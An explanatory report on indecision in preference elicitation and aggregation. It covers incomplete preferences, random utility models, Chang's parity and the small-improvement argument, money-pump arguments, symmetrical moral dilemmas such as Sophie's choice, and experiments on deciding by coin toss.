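# Indecision in Preference Elicitation and Social Choice

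## What indecision is and what preference models assume about it

In the study of preferences, indecision means declining to say that one option is better than another, whatever the reason. A survey respondent who picks "flip a coin" is undecided in this sense, and so is a patient who tells her doctor she cannot choose between two treatments. Indecision is common, especially in moral choices. It complicates efforts to learn what people prefer, because most methods have no way to represent it.

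Those methods usually run in two stages. In elicitation, a researcher asks people to compare options, mostly two at a time. In aggregation, someone combines many people's answers into one ranking or decision. An election does both at once, and researchers now use the same two stages to work out how automated systems should behave. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists projects on who should get a donor kidney, how to share food among food banks, and whom a runaway trolley or self-driving car should spare. Many such projects use forced-choice questions, which accept only "the first" or "the second" as an answer.

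Researchers prefer strict answers partly for practical reasons. When one kidney is available, an allocation rule has to choose who receives it. Strict answers are also easy to count, and each one shows which option a person leans towards. Researchers can use "I can't decide" only if they have a theory of what it means. They usually take it to mean that the two options are about equally good, which is sometimes true.

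### The relation behind the answers

Economists and logicians describe a person's preferences as a relation over a set of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* uses "at least as good as", written A ≽ B, as the basic relation. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, the person strictly prefers A. If only B ≽ A holds, she strictly prefers B. If both hold, she is indifferent, which means that she judges the two equally good. If neither holds, an earlier edition of the entry calls the options "incomparable", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

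Completeness is the assumption that this last case never happens. For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, since a person may shrug at both. A small bonus tells them apart. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-euro notes will take whichever one comes with an extra coin. Now take the encyclopedia's example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Tell her that one minor tomb would survive the destruction. She will probably be as stuck as before, although the tomb should have settled the matter if she had judged the two losses exactly equal. (The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that some pairs like this are comparable after all, under a fourth relation that she calls parity.)

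The argument about the coin also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The note with the coin is better than the bare note, which is as good as the other note, so the note with the coin is better than the other note too. Transitivity seems hard to give up for strict preferences, though philosophers have built counterexamples, but it is much less secure for indifference. The encyclopedia describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker might call each neighbouring pair equally good. Transitivity then makes her indifferent between the first cup and the last, which is absurd if she dislikes sweet coffee. One repair is to say that she prefers A to B only when the gap in value exceeds some just noticeable difference. This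 avoids the absurd result, but "too close to call" then no longer means "equal", and a chain of such answers doesn't show how the first and last options compare.

Completeness has long had doubters. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built the modern theory of utility, asked their readers to accept it "for the moment". They pictured an individual who, for any two imagined events, "possesses a clear intuition of preference". Cailloux and Destercke (2018), who quote these words in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, think that modellers may want to keep the assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and computation. It is not indispensable, since Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without it. Social choice theory, which studies how to aggregate individual preferences, mostly assumes that those preferences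 are complete and transitive. Hannu Nurmi notes this before arguing that people may quite plausibly violate completeness. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, argues that the field should allow incomplete preferences.

A gap in someone's preferences may only reflect a lack of experience. A diner who has tasted neither of two dishes may have a definite preference that a bite of each would reveal. Other gaps could be resolved in more than one way, and some, perhaps including the one between the pyramids and the panda, may never be resolved. Often they don't need to be. Someone who knows she likes A best of five options has no reason to rank the other four.

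An otherwise harmless gap in one person's preferences can matter when preferences are combined. The encyclopedia's simplest rule for combining them ranks X above Y if at least one person strictly prefers X and nobody strictly prefers Y. For simplicity, the encyclopedia allows incompleteness to be treated as indifference. Suppose that one of two friends prefers a holiday by the sea to one in the mountains, and the other cannot compare the two. Under this rule, the sea ranks above the mountains. That may well be fine, but the second friend never said that she would be equally happy with either.

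### What a person answers and what she thinks

Researchers see people's answers but not the judgments behind them. Flanigan and Si separate the two by giving each person an unobserved latent state and a reported answer that may differ from it. They offer two trolley cases. In one, the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and a bystander has no real reason to favour either. In the other, it will hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers, and she has very strong reasons on both sides that do not settle the choice, a state psychologists call conflict. She might answer "flip a coin" in both cases. Under forced choice, she would answer "first" or "second" in both, and her answers would look just like preferences.

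The word "complete" can obscure this distinction. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) allows three responses to a comparison (the first, the second, or undecided) and assumes complete preferences, meaning only that a person always gives exactly one of the three. Someone who has no judgment about many comparisons can meet that condition by answering "undecided" to each of them. So a complete set of answers is not evidence of complete preferences in the sense of the previous section.

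### One number for each option

Most models replace the relation with numbers. A utility function u gives each option a number such that a person strictly prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B), and is indifferent exactly when u(A) = u(B). This is possible only if her preferences are complete and transitive. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so they cannot represent two options as incomparable. If her preferences are incomplete, a function can still give A the higher number whenever she prefers A, but a higher number no longer means she prefers that option. Many functions then fit the same person, some ranking the pyramids above the panda and others ranking the panda above the pyramids. Under fairly broad conditions, the whole collection of functions is enough to recover what she does and does not prefer.

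Real people also change their answers when a researcher repeats the question, and a single fixed utility function cannot account for that. A random utility model adds noise. The person picks the option whose value plus a random error is highest. If the errors are independent draws from a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard choice for learning from comparisons:

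P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

If option i has utility 2 and option j has utility 1, the gap is 1 and the probability of choosing i is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%. A gap of 0.1 gives 52%, and a gap of zero gives 50%.

The formula has two possible outcomes, whose probabilities add up to one and depend only on the gap in utility. If a person wavers between i and j, choosing each about half the time, the model can therefore only represent them as valuing the two nearly equally. The same is true with other noise distributions, such as the normal errors of the older Thurstone-Mosteller model, which change the shape of the curve.

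A model that correctly predicts a 50% split between two options can still go wrong when a third is added. Suppose that a torn bystander, asked many times, spares her mother half the time when 1,000 strangers are on the other track, and still half the time when there are 1,300. Bradley-Terry then has to give both groups of strangers the same utility as the mother, so it predicts a coin toss between saving 1,000 strangers and saving 1,300, where nearly everybody would save the 1,300. The same problem arises whenever a modest improvement to one option doesn't change the choices of someone who is torn.

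Flanigan and Si attribute the problem to the subtraction. In their model, a person adds up the evidence for each option separately. For example, the sandwich and the bag might score 0.01 each, and the mother and the strangers 0.45 each. The difference is zero in both cases, but the totals are 0.02 and 0.90. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and related models are the special case of their model in which only the difference counts and what a person wants in one case does not depend on what happens in others.

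Cailloux and Destercke cite evidence against the defence that people have complete preferences and simply report them with random errors. If the errors were random, answers should not depend on how the question is asked, but they did in a 1988 experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues. One program would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partially for $250,000. When asked to choose, 48% of 104 subjects took the complete clean-up. Another 170 subjects did a matching task, in which they saw one program in full and filled in the value that would make the other equally good. Their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12% of cases.

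Cailloux and Destercke count this as incompleteness because they define a preference as an attraction that does not change when irrelevant things do. This definition is demanding, and one could still think that the subjects had a settled view that one of the two procedures measured badly. Either way, when an analyst fits a random utility model to answers to one kind of question, the results depend on the kind of question as well as on the people answering.

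### Sixteen voters

McElfresh and colleagues give an invented example in which how indecision is treated determines who wins an election. Sixteen people vote between X and Y. When the survey makes everyone choose, X wins by 10 to 6. When it allows "undecided", 4 vote for X, 5 vote for Y and 7 are undecided. An analyst can drop the undecided voters, or assume they consider the options equal and give half a vote to each side. The last column shows the utility gap Bradley-Terry would need to reproduce each count.

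| Count | X | Y | Winner | u_X − u_Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 10 | 6 | X | 0.51 |
| Undecided dropped | 4 | 5 | Y | −0.22 |
| Half a vote to each | 7.5 | 8.5 | Y | −0.13 |

With two options, the second and third counts always produce the same winner. If x people choose X, y choose Y and n are undecided, half-votes give X a total of x + n/2 and Y a total of y + n/2, so the difference is still x − y. Only the percentage margin shrinks, with Y's share falling from 56% to 53% in this example. An analyst who tries both treatments therefore learns nothing from their agreement on the winner.

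Only the forced vote can come out differently. If the nine decided voters answer the same way in both surveys, the seven undecided ones must have split 6 to 1 for X. If those seven each chose by tossing a fair coin, a split at least that favourable to X would occur about 6% of the time, and X would get enough votes to win outright about 23% of the time. An example with sixteen imaginary voters therefore cannot show that undecided people do anything other than choose at random, and McElfresh and colleagues went on to test that with a real survey about kidney patients.

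Who ought to win depends on what the seven were thinking, which the totals don't show. They may have leaned towards X but not wanted to be the ones to decide. In that case the forced vote recorded a real leaning, and X has the better claim. Or they may have been torn and, when forced to choose, picked whichever option was listed first. Then six of X's ten votes are due only to the order of the options, and the 5 to 4 count for Y better reflects what the voters preferred.

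McElfresh and colleagues collect most of the following candidate causes from philosophy, psychology and economics. One person can have several of them at once.

- Equality: the options seem equally good, or too similar to separate, like two nearly identical cars.
- Incomparability: neither option is better, and they are not equally good.
- Conflict: strong reasons favour each option and do not settle the choice.
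- Undesirable options: neither one is good enough to pick.
- Two attractive options: both are so good that giving up either is painful.
- Lack of information: the person feels unqualified to judge, as a voter may who knows little about the candidates.
- Unwillingness to be responsible: the person would rather that somebody or something else decided.

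## A choice between two careers

Philosophers often study the first two causes on that list, equality and incomparability, through a choice between careers. Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer on €80,000 a year or a clarinettist on €30,000. She has thought about both lives for months, and neither seems better to her. Then the law firm raises its offer to €81,000. She prefers this to the original offer, but she still doesn't find it better than the clarinet career.

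Like the spared tomb in the example of the pyramids and the panda, the raise suggests that she never judged the two careers equal. Philosophers disagree about what else it shows and whether a rational person can remain in her position.

### The small-improvement argument

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) sets out the reasoning in steps. A is the law career at €80,000, A+ is the same career at €81,000 and B is the clarinet.

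1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.
5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally good.

Step 4 depends on the principle that if two options are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. If A and B were equally good, B could replace A in premise 2. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts premise 3. The same steps work for preferences.

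Chang credits the first version of the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Leonard Savage had used related premises twenty years earlier as a behavioural test to tell preference from indifference, but he drew no conclusion about incomparability. Joseph Raz did in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he called this resistance to small improvements the "mark of incommensurability". He used "incommensurability" for what this report calls incomparability.

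The test works only if the raise improves the option in the respect that the person is comparing. If the graduate is asking only which career would serve music better, an extra €1,000 doesn't make the law job any better in that respect, and premise 2 fails. The raise must also be large enough for her to notice. Chang's example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. If one dollop of cream falls within the eater's margin of error, Chang recommends two dollops and some cinnamon.

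Even a noticeable raise can mislead if the graduate, like the coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar, misses small differences. Suppose she notices a difference only when it is worth more than €800 a year to her, and the clarinet is worth €500 a year more to her than law at €80,000. She can't tell which is better. She notices the €1,000 raise, but it puts law only €500 ahead of the clarinet, so she still can't tell which career is better. Her answers fit the argument, although all her values lie on one scale. A raise of more than €1,600, twice the smallest difference she notices, would avoid this. *Small amendment arguments* (2024), by van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, derives the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness.

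### Four explanations of the same answers

In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang recalls that she argues for parity by trying to eliminate other explanations, the first of which is ignorance. Perhaps one career is better and the graduate just doesn't know which. A career involves many things over forty years, so any overall judgment of it has a wide margin of error. If the graduate's estimate of the gap between the careers could be wrong by the equivalent of €20,000 a year, another €1,000 shouldn't change her judgment. On this view she isn't entitled to premises 1 and 3, because she knows only that she can't tell which career is better.

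Chang has two replies. The first is that people have authority over some comparisons. Which dessert tastes better to you right now is up to you. Once you have tasted both, there is nothing left to find out, yet you may still judge that neither tastes better, with or without the cream. She thinks the same holds for a patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of medium-grade headache, who must say which would hurt more. The second reply is that choosing well doesn't require knowledge. Someone who is fairly sure she turned off the kitchen lights need not go back to check. Chang calls this practical certainty and thinks people can have it about the claim that two options are not equal and neither is better.

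The first reply is convincing for desserts but less so for careers, because nobody can speak with authority about how forty years in a career will turn out. Chang's own remark that practical certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher weakens the second. She may have shown that ignorance cannot explain every hard choice, but it is still a very good explanation of why a twenty-two-year-old with two job offers finds it hard to choose.

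John Broome proposes instead that "better" is vague, like "bald". If the clarinet career stays fixed while the lawyer's salary rises from almost nothing to a fortune, the clarinet is better at the lowest salaries and law is better at the highest. For a range of salaries in between, "law is better" is neither true nor false, and an extra €1,000 moves the salary only slightly within that range. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument, taken alone, is consistent with this view. Johan Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) treats incomplete preferences and indeterminate ones as the two standard interpretations of the clarinettist's case.

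Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He uses what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose that at €80,000 the careers are incomparable, so that "law is better" and "the clarinet is better" are both false. As the salary rises, "law is better" eventually becomes true. Since "better" is vague, there should first be a range of salaries at which "law is better" is neither true nor false, while "the clarinet is better" stays false. But the principle makes "law is better" true throughout that range, so no such range can exist. Incomparability would then have to end at an exact salary, which is hard to believe.

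The principle has met with objections. Erik Carlson, in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), calls it dubious, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, builds a formal model of value that contains both vagueness and incommensurability. The vagueness explanation does not need the principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues for the explanation without using the principle, on the ground that it accounts for most of what is puzzling about such cases.

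Chang's main objection is that a stipulation can settle a borderline case of a vague term but not a hard choice. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, we can agree to count him as bald and there is nothing more to ask. If the graduate's friends agree to count law as the "better" career, she still has to work out which one to take. This has some force, though a stipulation may feel idle here because the question is important, even if "better" is vague. Hospital staff who must fix the moment at which a patient counts as dead won't feel that any line will do, even if "dead" is vague.

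Raz takes the graduate's answers at face value. On his view, the careers realise different goods, neither is better, and they are not equal. No hidden fact or more precise meaning of "better" would change that. Some improvements could still matter, since law at €1 million a year might be better than the clarinet even though law at €80,000 is incomparable with it.

Chang objects that people do choose careers rationally, and that they would have no basis for doing so if the options could not be compared. She also warns against inferring incomparability from the lack of a common unit. No unit measures both the pleasure of a slice of apple pie and the achievement of a lifetime, but the achievement plainly adds more to a life.

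Chang proposes that such options are on a par. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she uses what she calls the chaining argument to show that they are comparable. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, who are hard to rank. She starts with Talentlessi, a very bad painter who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and imagines a chain of painters from him to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and Chang holds that so small a difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart must then be comparable with every painter in the chain, including Michelangelo. By the small-improvement argument, he is not better than Michelangelo, worse or equally good, so there must be a fourth way of being comparable, which Chang calls parity.

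The paradox of the heap gives reason to be suspicious of the chaining argument. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument makes the same illicit use of vagueness, since "is comparable with" is a vague predicate. Each step then looks harmless, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Chang anticipated this problem and tried to answer it. But a defender of Raz can say that comparability ends somewhere along the chain without ending at any particular step, and that seems enough to stop the argument.

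### Acting before the conflict is settled

The graduate has to answer the law firm by Friday, whichever explanation is right. Levi (1986), in a book also titled *Hard Choices*, rejects the assumption that a person always has a single ranking of her values. People often have to act without having balanced their values. The graduate may be committed to both music and earning a decent living, without a settled view of how much each should count.

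In Levi's example, Jones owes money to Smith. Jones believes in paying his debts, so he must rank both paying in cash and paying by cheque above not paying. But this commitment doesn't require him to prefer one method of payment to the other, or to rank them equally. A person's commitments taken together usually leave several rankings permissible. Levi calls an option admissible if it comes top in at least one of these rankings, and holds that a rational person need only choose an admissible option.

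Amartya Sen reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing best options from unbeaten ones, which he calls "maximal". An option is best if it is at least as good as every other, and unbeaten if no other is better. These are equivalent when preferences are complete, but the graduate's are incomplete, so both careers are unbeaten and neither is best. Sen illustrates this with the donkey that starves between two haystacks. If it cannot rank the haystacks, neither is best, but either is better than starving, so it should eat one.

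Levi's rule is stricter than Sen's, and the difference appears once there is a third option. If each job is scored out of ten for income and for music, law gets 10 and 0, and the clarinet gets 0 and 10. An orchestra now offers the graduate a post as its lawyer, which scores 3 on both counts. She thinks any weighting of income against music is permissible. Sen's rule allows her to take the post because neither law nor the clarinet beats it on both counts. Levi's rule excludes it because it doesn't come top under any weighting. Its weighted average is always 3, while the better of the other two always averages at least 5. If the post scored 7 on both counts, it would come top whenever income had between 30% and 70% of the weight, and Levi's rule would allow it.

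In both versions, neither option is better outright when the post is compared with law alone or with the clarinet alone. A survey of only pairwise comparisons therefore could not distinguish the sensible compromise from the poor one. Levi argues more generally in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* that pairwise comparisons cannot always determine whether a choice is acceptable.

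### The money pump

Levi and Sen both assume that a rational person can have gaps in her preferences. The best-known argument against this is that such a person could end up paying for something she already had. Gustafsson (2022) gives a careful version in *Money-Pump Arguments*. As before, let A be the law job at €80,000 and B the clarinet. Let A-minus be the law job at €79,000. The graduate prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them, and she knows in advance which offers are coming.

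She starts with A, and a dealer offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. He then offers to swap B for A-minus. She doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so she may accept again. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with the law job at €79,000, when she could have kept it at €80,000 by refusing the first. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second swap.

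The dealer cannot count on this, as Gustafsson admits. Nothing makes the graduate accept either offer, and if she stops after the first, he has only swapped one job for another. Gustafsson still argues that making both swaps is irrational, and that if a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be too, unless the person's beliefs or preferences were already irrational. Wlodek Rabinowicz has denied that this follows, using a case close to Levi's picture. Suppose the graduate is torn between two rankings, one with the clarinet on top and one with both versions of the law job above it. The first swap fits the first ranking and the second swap fits the second, but making both fits neither, because both rankings put A above A-minus. Each swap is therefore permissible even though making both is not. Gustafsson replies that a rule against making both swaps cannot guide her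 at any moment if it never forbids either one.

A more natural reply is that when the dealer offers A-minus, she will remember that she used to have A and refuse to end up with something worse. Gustafsson objects that she can no longer have A by then, and its loss is a sunk cost. Someone who reached the choice between B and A-minus by another route could take either, and the graduate now faces the same two options.

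Or she could decide at the outset to end up with A or with B, and then stick to that plan. If the plan makes her act against her preferences, Gustafsson thinks following it is irrational. If she changes her preferences to suit the plan, she has filled the gap, which is what he argues she should do. She might also care about not being exploited. He thinks it irrational to care about that for its own sake, though he grants that this limits what people may rationally want and so goes beyond a purely formal theory. The most difficult version for him requires only that she follow her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He concedes that this would block his argument if rationality required it, but answers that if she doesn't prefer sticking to the plan, it is hard to see what would be irrational about leaving it.

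Gustafsson argues that the graduate's mistake was accepting the first swap. It could lead to something worse than A and could not lead to anything she prefers to A, so she should have been cautious and refused. But he then constructs a second series of offers in which being cautious costs her money. She again starts with the law job at €80,000.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
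| 1 | Law at €79,000 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Law at €78,000 | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Clarinet at €30,000 | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | Clarinet at €29,000 | Law at €80,000 |

She reasons backwards from offer 4, where she has no preference and so might accept or decline. Declining offer 3 could therefore leave her with the clarinet at €29,000 and could not get her anything she prefers to the clarinet at €30,000, so, being cautious, she accepts offer 3. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between law at €78,000 and the clarinet at €30,000, and again she might accept or decline. Declining offer 1 could therefore leave her with law at €78,000 and could not get her anything she prefers to law at €79,000. So she accepts offer 1 and pays €1,000, although declining all four offers would have kept her original job at no cost.

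This clever construction shows that gaps plus this kind of caution lead to a guaranteed loss, but only if she treats her own later choices as beyond her control. She could instead start by picking an option to which she prefers nothing else on offer, such as the law job at €80,000. She will still prefer nothing to it among the options that remain later, so she can stick to it without acting against a preference. (Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such option among the three and cannot plan this way, which is why money pumps are more persuasive against circular preferences.) Gustafsson can still say that nothing obliges her to stick to the plan, but that is a much weaker charge than saying she is bound to lose money. Whether the argument proves incomplete preferences irrational depends on whether a rational person may give weight to what she has already turned down or planned,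 and it seems odd to forbid that when she loses nothing she wants by doing so.

Gustafsson's standard is also less demanding than it may sound, because a person can meet it without having ranked every pair of options in advance. She has a gap, in his sense, only if she would find no ranking after comparing two options, so the diner who has tasted neither dish may not have a gap.

### What to ask the graduate

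The explanations make different predictions about how the graduate would respond to further questions. The table assumes that the raise is noticeable but modest and that she describes her state of mind correctly.

| Explanation | After a small raise | After learning all about both careers | "Is one of them better?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Takes the law job | Still finds them equal | "No, they're equally good" |
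| Ignorance | Probably still undecided | Decides, unless they prove equal | "Perhaps, but I can't tell which" |
| Vagueness | Still undecided | Still undecided | "There's no definite answer" |
| Incomparability | Still undecided | Still undecided | "No, and they aren't equal" |
| Parity | Still undecided | Still undecided | "No, and they aren't equal" |

The raise distinguishes equality from the other possibilities, and a careful questioner would try improving each option in turn. If the graduate stays undecided when the law job improves but chooses the clarinet when that improves, she was probably already leaning towards the clarinet. Gustafsson assumes that a real gap should withstand small changes to either option. Chang cites work by Messerli and Reuter (2016) suggesting that people make the judgments the argument requires, and experimenters have also tried the test on shoppers and gamblers.

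Information is harder to use as a test because nobody can supply all of it. A more practical method is to vary the lawyer's salary and record the range over which the graduate stays undecided, say from €60,000 to €110,000, then measure the range again after she has spent a month in a law office and a month with an orchestra. If the range shrinks a lot, ignorance probably explained much of her indecision, but not necessarily all of it, because the experience may also have changed what she values. If the range hardly changes, that is evidence against ignorance as the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the two months may have taught her the wrong things.

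To test for vagueness, a questioner could borrow Chang's thought experiment and ask the graduate whether she would still have something to decide if everyone agreed to count the law career as better. Few people will have a reliable answer. Incomparability and parity look the same on every line of the table, and it isn't clear that any question about pairs of options could separate them. Raz and Chang disagree about whether the two careers stand in some further relation, and the graduate would say "neither" whether or not they do.

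A single question with three possible answers is even less useful for telling the five explanations apart, because the graduate would answer "undecided" under all of them. She might also agree to a coin flip under any of them, or because she would rather not be the one who chooses.

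## Sophie's choice and the wish not to decide

Some choices are so terrible that nobody would blame a person for refusing to make them. The example philosophers discuss most is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. Sophie arrives at a Nazi concentration camp with her son and daughter. A guard tells her to choose which child will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die.

Most moral conflicts are between two different rules. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student in wartime France who wanted to join the Free French forces but was his mother's only consolation. He could in principle decide by working out which duty took priority. Sophie can't, because she has the same duty to protect each child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that it makes no sense to say a rule overrides itself. Philosophers call such dilemmas symmetrical.

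Even when the reasons for two options are symmetrical, a small improvement to one may not settle the choice. In the novel, Sophie gives up her daughter. Mancini and Gangemi (2021), in *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings*, interpret her as having reasoned that the girl was less likely to survive than the boy. If so, a mother who cared only about the expected number of surviving children would have found the choice easy, but hardly any parent would. Like the graduate after the law firm's raise, Sophie could know that one option was better in some respect and still be just as torn.

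### One duty or two

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who wrote the book *Moral Dilemmas* (1988) and later co-wrote *Indecision Modeling*, thinks that moral duties can really conflict. According to Philosophy Talk's *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Ambiguity*, he finds symmetrical cases the most compelling. On the usual account, a person in a genuine dilemma has two duties and can fulfill either but not both, and neither overrides the other.

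Opponents argue that this description leads to a contradiction:

1. Sophie ought to save her son.
2. Sophie ought to save her daughter.
3. She cannot save both.
4. If a person ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
5. If a person ought to do something, she can do it.
6. By 1, 2 and 4, Sophie ought to save both. By 5, she can save both, which contradicts 3.

Bernard Williams rejected step 4 and E. J. Lemmon rejected step 5, but another argument uses neither step. Saving the daughter means not saving the son. If Sophie ought to do something, it seems she also ought to do whatever that action brings about. So if she ought to save her daughter, she ought not to save her son. She would then have a duty to save him and a duty not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the better argument because its principles are harder to give up. Defenders of dilemmas commonly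 deny that a duty to act extends to whatever the action brings about.

Michael Zimmerman avoids both contradictions by giving Sophie a single duty, to save one child or the other. Most people already think this way about a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers. He does nothing wrong, whichever he saves. Alan Donagan's view has much the same result. He held that moral rules have no real exceptions because each rule has its conditions built in, so a mother's duty would be to protect her children as far as she can. R. M. Hare explained apparent conflicts by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level people follow simple rules, such as "protect your child", which sometimes clash. They can then resolve the clash by thinking critically about the consequences. If the consequences give Sophie no reason to favour one child, she does no wrong by saving either.

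Unlike the swimmer, who only has to rescue somebody, Sophie has to name a child for the guard to kill. Some philosophers think the single-duty reply works less well when every available act seems forbidden.

Sophie's guilt is another argument that she has two duties. She will feel guilty whichever child she names, and we would think less of her if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, then she does wrong either way. Opponents answer that she ought to feel regret, however intense, and that calling it guilt assumes what is in dispute. Simon Blackburn, in "Dilemmas: Dithering, Plumping, and Grief", notes that people may owe others something even where no duties conflicted. For example, a coach who rightly picks Agnes over Belinda will still encourage Belinda and offer her some tips.

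Much of this disagreement is about what the word "dilemma" should mean. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, holds that a person in a genuine dilemma does wrong whatever she does, and deserves blame or guilt for it. That is hard to believe of Sophie. Another encyclopedia entry, *Moral Dilemmas*, gives a weaker test, which is whether failing to save her son would be wrong if she had no moral reason to save her daughter instead. It would, and the same holds with the children reversed, so Sophie has two conflicting duties in this weaker sense, and one can say so without blaming her.

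McElfresh and colleagues cite Donagan, Hare and Blackburn for disagreements over details, but they report that many philosophers accept a coin flip as a reasonable response to indecision. They name Peter Railton as an exception. If Sophie has a single duty to save one child or the other, she can fulfil it by tossing a coin, but if she has two duties, the coin only settles which one she breaks. Tossing a coin would at least meet an objection by Charles Larmore, quoted in *Sophie and Moral Dilemmas* (2007), that choosing one child means attributing greater value to that child's life.

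### Three reasons to toss a coin

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. A person chooses when she takes an option because she has reason to prefer it. She picks when she wants one of several options but has no preference among them, like a shopper taking one of several identical tins of soup. If Sophie's reasons really are symmetrical, she can only pick. The comparison sounds grotesque because the shopper doesn't care which tin she gets. Jon Elster therefore reserved "indifference" for trivial choices and used "indeterminacy" for high-stakes choices where the arguments are equally strong.

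A coin is a convenient way to pick, but people may also want to flip one for reasons unrelated to a tie. Suppose that two miners, Ana and Ben, are trapped at opposite ends of a mine, and the rescue team has one drill. Drilling for Ana gives her a 60% chance of survival, while drilling for Ben gives him a 50% chance. Whoever the team leaves will die, and the team's leader knows nothing else that matters.

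If the leader wants a coin only to break ties, she has no reason to toss one here, because Ana's chance of survival is better. Tossing a coin would lower the expected number of survivors from 0.60 to 0.55.

Fairness may still give her a reason to toss a coin. If she drills for Ana without tossing, Ben has no chance of surviving, whereas a toss gives him a 25% chance and Ana 30%. John Broome defends lotteries on similar grounds. When two people have a claim to something that can't be divided, a lottery gives each of them at least a chance of getting it. The claims needn't be exactly equal, since it would be odd if the slightest difference made Ben's count for nothing. But she also has to weigh fairness against the expected number of lives saved. A leader who would toss a coin when the chances are 60% and 50% might well refuse when they are 90% and 5%.

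The leader may also be sure that Ana should get the drill and still not want to be the one who leaves Ben to die. A coin flip would spare her that, and so would an order from headquarters to drill for Ana, although the order would give Ben no chance. Her reluctance could be just as strong if Ana's chance were 90% and Ben's 5%, because she would still be abandoning somebody. One could therefore find out why she wants a coin by widening the gap between the miners' chances or by offering to let someone else decide.

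There is evidence that people hand over decisions to avoid responsibility. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* cites studies in which people preferred to delegate when they wanted to escape blame, might regret the result, or were choosing for others. The article treats letting chance decide as a special way of delegating.

### Equal arguments, but no coin

Philosophers mostly accept deciding by coin toss, but ordinary people often do not. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, gave 119 students at a Dutch university a story about a car crash. A 69-year-old woman and the 32-year-old man who caused the crash both need intensive care, but the hospital has room for only one. One doctor would save the woman because she was not at fault, and another would save the man because he has longer to live. A third finds the two arguments equally strong.

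Half the students said which doctor they agreed with. The others read that the third doctor also recommended a coin flip, and they chose whether it was most appropriate to save the woman, save the man or toss the coin. Keren and Teigen repeated the experiment with a question about what would be fair, and then with two patients who needed a kidney.

| Experiment | Judged the arguments equally strong | Chose the coin |
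|---|---|---|
| Crash, most appropriate action | 36 of 61 (59%) | 10 of 58 (17%) |
| Crash, with a focus on fairness | 34 of 45 (76%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |
| Two kidney patients | 40 of 76 (53%) | 20 of 76 (26%) |

In the first experiment, most students thought the arguments equally strong, but fewer than one in five wanted the coin. Asking about fairness made the coin more popular, though it remained a minority choice. This is a problem for any survey that offers "flip a coin" as its only indecision option, because people who think neither alternative is better may still reject the coin and name one of the two, which the survey will record as a preference.

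Such people may have been leaning towards someone all along. In the first experiment, the man received 15 of the 25 one-sided judgments and 31 of the 48 one-sided choices. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a little over two-thirds of the students who shifted from "equal" to a name chose the man. This suggests a leaning, but the groups were too small to rule out an even split.

Keren and Teigen suggest several reasons why people dislike deciding by coin toss: it means giving up control, it is associated with gambling, and people expect a decision-maker to have reasons and to answer for the outcome. They mention that Michigan's supreme court publicly reprimanded a judge who tossed a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. In a Swiss survey about where to put nuclear waste, only 26% of respondents found a lottery acceptable.

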